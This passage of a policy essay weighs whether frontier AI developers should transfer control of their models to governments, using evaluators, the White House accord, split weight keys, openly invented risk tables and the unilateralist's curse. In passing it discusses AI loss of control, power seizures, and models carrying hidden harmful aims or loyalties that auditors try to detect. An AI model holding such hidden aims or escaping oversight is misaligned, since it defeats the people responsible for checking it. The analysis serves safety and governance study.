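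If the companies set the limit themselves, they would run into antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming a cartel. Amodei's September plan for coordination among companies has the same problem, and he wants the government to grant a waiver. The voluntary agreements that the Defense Production Act allows might solve this problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

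Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have a desk, an access badge, a company computer and the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams, and could speak directly to employees. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman promised OpenAI would accept them too, though he did not endorse all of Amodei's plan.

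Testers who see only a finished model learn little about how the company trained it. Evaluators embedded in the company could check whether it follows the practices it claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They could check Anthropic's own slowdown, for example. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the training run it delayed, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as exempt safety work under its 14-day rule. An evaluator with access to the schedule and the computer logs could settle the first complaint quickly. The second would be harder to settle, because research that makes a model easier to control often also makes it more capable.

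An evaluator cannot stop a company from doing something. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator with legal powers, and even that is not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Officials had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. AI evaluators could only publicize their concerns, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when the contract allows. Amodei's November outline would make evaluators mandatory, so a company could no longer remove them.

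### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, partly to ensure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

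The accord leaves decision rights inside the companies. Each chooses its own auditor, and no testing method is required, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The strongest new check is the directors' committee, whose power depends on who can replace the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who blocked a model he wanted to release.

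The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump called its approach "self-policing", according to a law firm's summary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). It may still have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers. A signatory that advertised outside audits it never had would be open to such action, but a claim to have "robust" controls is hard to disprove.

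Amodei welcomed and signed the accord, but he argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, InfoCom reports. In February, Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause, which supports his argument. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, so the accord could become a first draft of a law.

### Splitting the key to the weights

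A company could make some of its promises harder to break by splitting the key to its encrypted weights among several parties, as MacAskill proposes for the founders of his project. In 2025 Anthropic began using a similar scheme internally, requiring two people to authorise access to the weights of its most powerful models. Both work for Anthropic, so the rule guards against a thief or a rogue employee but not the company's leadership.

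Outside AI, independent parties already share control of cryptographic keys successfully. The root key that secures the internet's address system is kept in locked facilities in the United States, and it can be used only when at least three of the seven trusted volunteers assigned to a site are present.

A developer that splits the key to its model would have to choose carefully which holders can unlock it together. Suppose the developer, a ministry and an independent evaluator each hold one part, and any two parts unlock the model. The ministry could not run it alone, but the ministry and the evaluator could run it together over the developer's objection. If the developer wants only to be checked, it should instead split the key into two halves, keep one, and give the ministry and the evaluator each a copy of the other. The developer would then need the agreement of at least one of them,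 and they could not use the model without the developer, even together.

Under Bostrom's scheme, a group of countries would share control of the data centres, instead of the weights, by sending signed messages. If M countries hold keys, the data centres run only while at least N messages arrive. Setting N = M − K + 1 lets any K countries shut them down. With nine countries and N = 4, any six can stop the machines, because only three countries are left to send messages. Bostrom intends this to discourage the US government from seizing the company or cheating its foreign investors, so his rule makes stopping difficult. MacAskill's plan makes stopping easier, because six of nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, so any four can block it.

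A model is still vulnerable while it is running. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, but in 2025 researchers extracted secrets from several such processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. People can also approve the wrong thing. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several people to approve each large transfer, but in February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from it by changing what the approvers saw on their screens. An official asked to approve a training run would similarly depend on the company to describe it honestly.

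The company can take back sole control when the agreement expires, provided every key-holder has complied with it. But if one of them has copied the decrypted weights, no agreement can get them back. No leading developer is known to share such a key with a government.

### Open global investment

Bostrom argues that a developer should not hand over its system. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares, and the host government regulates the work. That government also promises not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model. Anthropic's listing on 19 November moved the situation closer to it, because ordinary investors in many countries can now buy the company's stock.

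He gives three main reasons. Property law and company law already exist and courts know how to apply them, so they may survive the strain of an AI breakthrough better than a new institution would. Wide ownership gives powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company, and offers rival states a share of the profits and votes as an alternative to sabotage. The model is also feasible, because private investors supply the money and the companies' present owners have less reason to resist. He also argues that, unlike in a government project, the company and the government could each block a dangerous use, so a leader who wanted to misuse the system would have to win over both.

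Regulation is usually slow, and Bostrom concedes that rules alone could not keep up if AI improved very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by writing regulations. He proposes closer contact between company and state, through regular meetings with senior officials, government staff inside the company, or a formal partnership. He accepts that this would require extra protection for shareholders, since a government so deeply involved could more easily take over.

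Investors would worry about government seizure in any case. Defence contractors discourage the government from taking them over by spreading factories across important political districts, but AI companies would employ far fewer people relative to their value, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment. Sanders's proposal for a 50% tax payable in stock suggests that the pressure Bostrom feared has already begun. Bostrom proposes treaties, overseas holding companies, and keeping data centres and model weights in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything.

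The overseas data centres are the weakest part of his plan. Each extra site with a copy of the weights gives spies another place to attack, and the draft SL5 standard would require each secure enclave to fit inside one site. American export rules could also forbid the transfer. If the company became dangerous, the protection it gained from the overseas sites would make it harder for the state to step in.

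Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have little say. He also concedes that taxes on the profits would go mainly to the host country, that the host might restrict exports of the best systems, and that China would probably continue its own programme however many shares it could buy. He presents the model as a temporary arrangement on the way to superintelligence.

MacAskill's draft treaty, which would let investors buy in but give votes only to countries, is partly a response to this approach. They disagree about whether investors should have a say in how people develop AGI. Shareholders who can vote may also want the company to go faster. There was little sign of this on 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose about 7% in the morning after Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. That delay was only six weeks,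 and shareholders might react very differently to a delay of a year.

### Do these rules protect the leaders?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks claimed that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to win rules that would burden start-ups, and that it was largely responsible for a rush of state laws. After Amodei's November essay, Le Pogam made a similar charge, that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Chinese version from the state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

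This has happened in other industries. In 2009 the tobacco company Philip Morris supported a law that put cigarettes under federal regulation. Products already on the market could stay, but new ones generally needed clearance. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had backed a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among its most important customers. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 has similar thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Training GPT-4 took about twice that many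 operations.

This answers Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but not the concern about mid-sized companies. If complying cost $50 million a year, it would take 5% of a challenger's $1 billion research budget and about 0.3% of a leader's $15 billion budget.

The speed limit is harder to explain as self-protection. In Anthropic's version, the wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If Congress copied that, the leader would have to wait while a company that was catching up could carry on, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. The tobacco law suggests that the charge of capture would be largely right if a bill let the leaders keep selling models that a newcomer would need permission to release. Anthropic's June proposal would allow officials to withdraw a model already on sale, so it gives existing products no such protection.

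Capture looks more likely under some of the other instruments. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI's competitors failed. In one version of Bostrom's model, the state favours a single company, restricts its rivals' access to chips and waives antitrust law so that the company can buy them. This would create a legal monopoly. Bostrom describes the arrangement as a way to give a careful developer a long lead.

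The opposite complaint is that these rules are too lenient on the leading developers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards still badly inadequate, though he notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws. Sacks, by contrast, objected in 2026 to Trump's planned 90-day review, which would have mainly affected the largest companies.

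## When would handing over reduce the risk?

After considering these partial transfers, a developer still has to decide whether to go further. A handover would lower some risks and raise others, so the developer needs to estimate each one before adding them up.

### Four routes to catastrophe

People could lose control of the AI because its holder built a misaligned system. Someone else could cause a disaster by stealing the weights or recklessly deploying their own system. A small group could use the system to seize power, and fear of the system could start a war between major states.

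Suppose a developer with a short lead makes the estimates below. The numbers are invented. The developer assumes that at most one of these catastrophes will happen, so it can add the percentages.

| Route | Company keeps control | Handover to one government | Handover with binding checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Theft, or a rival's reckless deployment | 12% | 6% | 6% |
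| Seizure of power | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| War | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Total | 27% | 29% | 24% |

Handing control to a government slightly reduces the risk that humans lose control of the system, because the government can end the race among domestic companies, though it might go on racing foreign ones. It also halves the risk from theft and reckless rivals, because a government can guard the weights better and restrain careless developers at home. But the risk of a seizure of power triples, because the same officials might control the system, the police and the army. War also becomes three times as likely, since a rival that expects a state to use the system against it has more reason to attempt sabotage. Binding checks, such as outside auditors with access to the weights and laws that ordinary courts can enforce, cut the risk of a seizure of power from 9% to 4%.

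The ranking depends on the estimated chance of a seizure of power. Under a government, the other three routes add up to 20%, so a handover is safer than keeping control if that chance is below 7% and more dangerous if it is above 7%. Someone impressed by the record of rich democracies might put it at 4% even without new checks, while someone who watched the Department of War punish Anthropic might put it at 12%. Neither could prove the other wrong, because nobody can measure the chance.

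The result also depends on other estimates. If the government took custody before its secure site was ready, and the risk from theft and rivals stayed at 12%, the total risk would be 30% even for a handover with checks. Adding the risks from each route also treats the routes as equally bad. A developer who thought that people might recover from a dictatorship, and so counted a seizure of power as half as bad as the rest, would get 25.5 for keeping control and 24.5 for a handover without checks. Someone who feared that an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent would not apply that discount.

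Treating the routes as mutually exclusive makes little difference here. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 25% for keeping control, 26% for a plain handover and 22% for a handover with checks, so the order would be the same.

Amodei thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, the numbers in each column depend on that holder's habits, and either holder could lower its own numbers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That suggests a company can lower its risk of theft, but also that the risk may have been higher than it assumed.

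### How far apart careful estimates can be

Two analysts worked through Karnofsky's scenario together and estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One said 25% and the other 56%.

The more pessimistic analyst added up the chances of four ways Magma might build a system that reliably shared human values, giving 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% to each of three known lines of research. The other analyst put the chance that the system would do what its makers intended without special effort at 10–60%, then considered how often Magma could repair a failure with help from AI assistants. They thought their estimates might settle within 10–50% and 42–78%, respectively, after a few months of full-time thought, so the ranges barely overlap.

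These two people worked from the same scenario and wrote up their reasoning together, yet they ended 31 points apart. That difference is much larger than the 2-point gap in the table between keeping control and a plain handover.

But much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and it would be just as hard for a government. An error about this cancels out only partly when the two columns are compared, because the table assumes a government would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth. If the company's risk were 40% instead of 10%, the government's would be 32%, and the totals would be 57% for keeping control and 53% for handing over, even without checks. If the company's risk were only 5%, the totals would be 22% for keeping control and 25% for handing over. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to favour a handover, provided they expect the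 government to be more careful than the company. Greenblatt is pessimistic about alignment but doubts that the government would be more careful.

Published estimates of the overall danger do not help much with the comparison. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, the write-up of a talk, gives a chance of about 10–20% that AI takes over if companies deploy transformative AI within ten years using the speaker's favourite plan. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has given the same range for AI wiping out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The two estimates measure different things, and neither compares one holder with another. The two analysts suggested further research on how Magma's strategy would change if it were a government.

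### Too early or too late

Unlike Szilard's patent, a frontier AI system needs a recipient that can run it, and the US government is not ready to do so. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The bill would prepare the government to block models but do little to prepare it to take custody of one. It may not pass soon, since Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American AI legislation as largely stalled.

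One advantage of an early transfer is that mistakes would do less harm. If jhallard is right about how fast models lose their value, companies would soon surpass a system that a ministry mishandled this year. Officials would also learn from the experience while the danger was still moderate.

A late transfer would have greater consequences, because the system might by then do most of its developers' research, and would leave less time to prepare. Rival states would be at their most nervous, and officials in a crisis would have no time to write a statute or recruit auditors. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

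The table can show when waiting lowers the risk. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that Congress will create binding checks within a year. If Congress does, the developer hands over control at a risk of 24%. If it doesn't, the developer keeps control at a risk of 27%. The average risk of waiting is then 25.5%, which is lower than the risk of handing over now or deciding now to keep control for good.

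Waiting is better only if the developer will still be free to refuse. Suppose a crisis would force a hasty transfer, with a risk of 35%, if Congress failed to act. The average risk of waiting would then be 29.5%, slightly worse than handing over now. Both calculations assume that the year of waiting adds no danger beyond what the table already includes, which favors waiting.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by preparing for the transfer early but delaying the transfer itself. It could negotiate the agreement, let the government build the site, and practise the whole procedure with an obsolete model. Officials would then have a tested plan if a crisis came.

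### Keeping the option to reverse

The order of the transfers also matters, because custody is much harder to reverse than a veto or test access. A developer that is unsure about a government would be better off transferring the more reversible rights first and watching how officials use them. If they block one model for good reasons and another because its maker criticised the president, the developer has evidence of how they use their power that a forecast could not have provided.

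If the handover is reversible, a court or legislature can end it when the recipient turns out to be slow or incompetent. But if the recipient's leaders use the system to seize power, they will probably disable the court and legislature too, so an expiry date does little to lower the 9% in the table. Splitting control among several bodies from the start might lower it a good deal.

Keeping control isn't fully reversible either. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and if competitors overtake it, it may have nothing left that a government wants. It could also keep postponing the decision indefinitely. To prevent that, it could announce in advance what would start the next stage of a transfer, such as a model crossing a stated danger threshold or a serious breach of the developer's security.

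### When the most optimistic developer decides

So far the comparison has involved one developer, but several could soon hold similar systems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. This can happen even if none of them is selfish, because the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for all.

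The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of the action to the world, with a negative V meaning harm. Each of N parties estimates V with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x, the chance that at least one party acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is then about 0.84, so a single party would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party acts rises to 29% with two parties, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. This happens because the highest guess decides the outcome, and the highest guess gets further from the truth as the group grows. Averaging many independent guesses, by contrast, usually brings a group closer to the truth.

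The unilateralist's curse applies to deployment. If five developers have similarly dangerous models and each decides for itself whether its own is safe enough to release, the one that most underestimates the danger will release first.

It also applies to handing over. Suppose that giving any one of the five systems to a certain government would make the world less safe. Four developers distrust that government and refuse, but the fifth trusts it and transfers its weights, so the government gets a frontier system anyway. A developer that is the only one that wants to hand over its system should ask whether the others know something it doesn't.

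One refusal can also block a good plan that needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the underworld would release the god Baldr only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If a joint pause had a true value of +1 and needed all five developers to agree, the same formula gives a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly refuse.

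A party that recognises the problem can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In a version of the model where everyone initially thinks the action is as likely to be good as bad, a party on its own should act if it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The parties can also share what they know or take a majority vote. With five parties and a harmful action of value −1, a vote would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to about 3%.

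A vote among AI companies would work less well than that. They hire one another's staff and read the same research, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes a majority less informative. The vote would also tend to exclude opponents. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take a risky action because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. Someone who considers superintelligence too dangerous to build, for example, is unlikely to run a company that is building it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, which in this case favours leaving the decision to a legislature. But national laws can recreate the curse between countries, because the most enthusiastic government will allow what the others forbid.

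The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done enormous good, citing Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, so calls for caution should rest on specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among colleagues with the same clearance.

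Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often catch one person's mistake, as when drug trials reject a molecule that an optimistic chemist proposed. He thinks the curse matters most where there is a small chance of extreme harm, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. This seems right for releasing a frontier model or giving away its weights, since no later trial would catch the error. It is a much weaker reason to silence a whistleblower inside a state AI project, because other people can check the whistleblower's claims and respond to them.

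### The developer's opinion of itself

The curse would arise even if every developer were impartial, and developers are not impartial. Amodei warns that authoritarian states might build AI first, and argues that a careful company that succeeds commercially can push others to be careful. Both claims may be true, but any leading developer could say much the same, and they cannot all be the safest.

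Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that companies slow down. He does not think the industry's leader should set the pace, even if its concern is genuine. thezvi adds that a company that races to set a good example also makes its competitors race. Karnofsky, who is friendlier to the companies, thinks anyone tempted to take a real risk of deploying a misaligned system before others do should set a high bar for doing so, because people are biased towards believing the world is better off if they go first.

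Even a small bias can change which option looks safer. If the developer put the risk of loss of control at 10% when a fair figure was 13%, the total risk of keeping control would be 30%, making the plain handover slightly safer at 29%. Officials have a similar bias in favour of their own government. A company can also be biased towards handing over its system, for instance if it faces ruinous lawsuits and wants someone else to be responsible.

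The developer could instead ask professional forecasters with no stake in the outcome to estimate how dangerous each possible holder would be. It would give them descriptions of each holder's security breaches, budget, staff and legal constraints, without the names. It would be hard to disguise the holders fully, but if the forecasters consistently rated the developer as more dangerous than it rated itself, its directors would need a good explanation for the difference.

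### What a recipient should have to show

A developer can replace some of this guesswork with tests, provided it runs them before transferring anything it cannot get back.

| Condition | A check before the transfer |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | A published law names the recipient and sets its purpose, budget and expiry date |
| Security | Outside experts spend months trying to steal a dummy file of weights from the site |
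| Technical competence | The recipient's own staff find a harmful aim that the developer has hidden in an older model |
| Willingness to stop | Officials publish danger thresholds and halt an expensive training run in a rehearsal |
| Protection against a seizure of power | A senior official tries to run a test model without the other key-holders and fails, and auditors examine the weights and training data for hidden loyalties |
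| Enforceable usage limits | Independent lawyers confirm that people harmed by a breach could sue in an ordinary court, and that staff could report one without going to prison |
| Lower risk of war | Rival governments receive notice of the project's purpose, and both sides try out an emergency channel |
| Reversibility | The recipient returns an older model on request while inspectors watch |

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The outside experts could not match the years of effort and the access a leading state would bring to a real theft. Staff who find an aim the developer planted might still miss one that a coup plotter hid more carefully. The reversibility test is the weakest because it cannot rule out a secret copy.

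Some conditions also matter more than others. If the recipient lacks adequate security or safeguards against a seizure of power, the handover in the table becomes more dangerous than keeping control, so the developer should insist on both. The developer can be more flexible about the recipient's technical competence, since its own engineers could run the system under contract at first.

A developer that wants to keep its system could set conditions that no government would ever meet, or declare that the recipient had failed them, much as OpenAI could under its assist clause. The developer should therefore publish its conditions early and name an independent panel to apply them. The panel should also test the developer against the same conditions. A company fails the fifth condition if its chief executive can run its best model without anyone else's approval, and such a company should accept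 outside key-holders whether or not a government is ready to take over.
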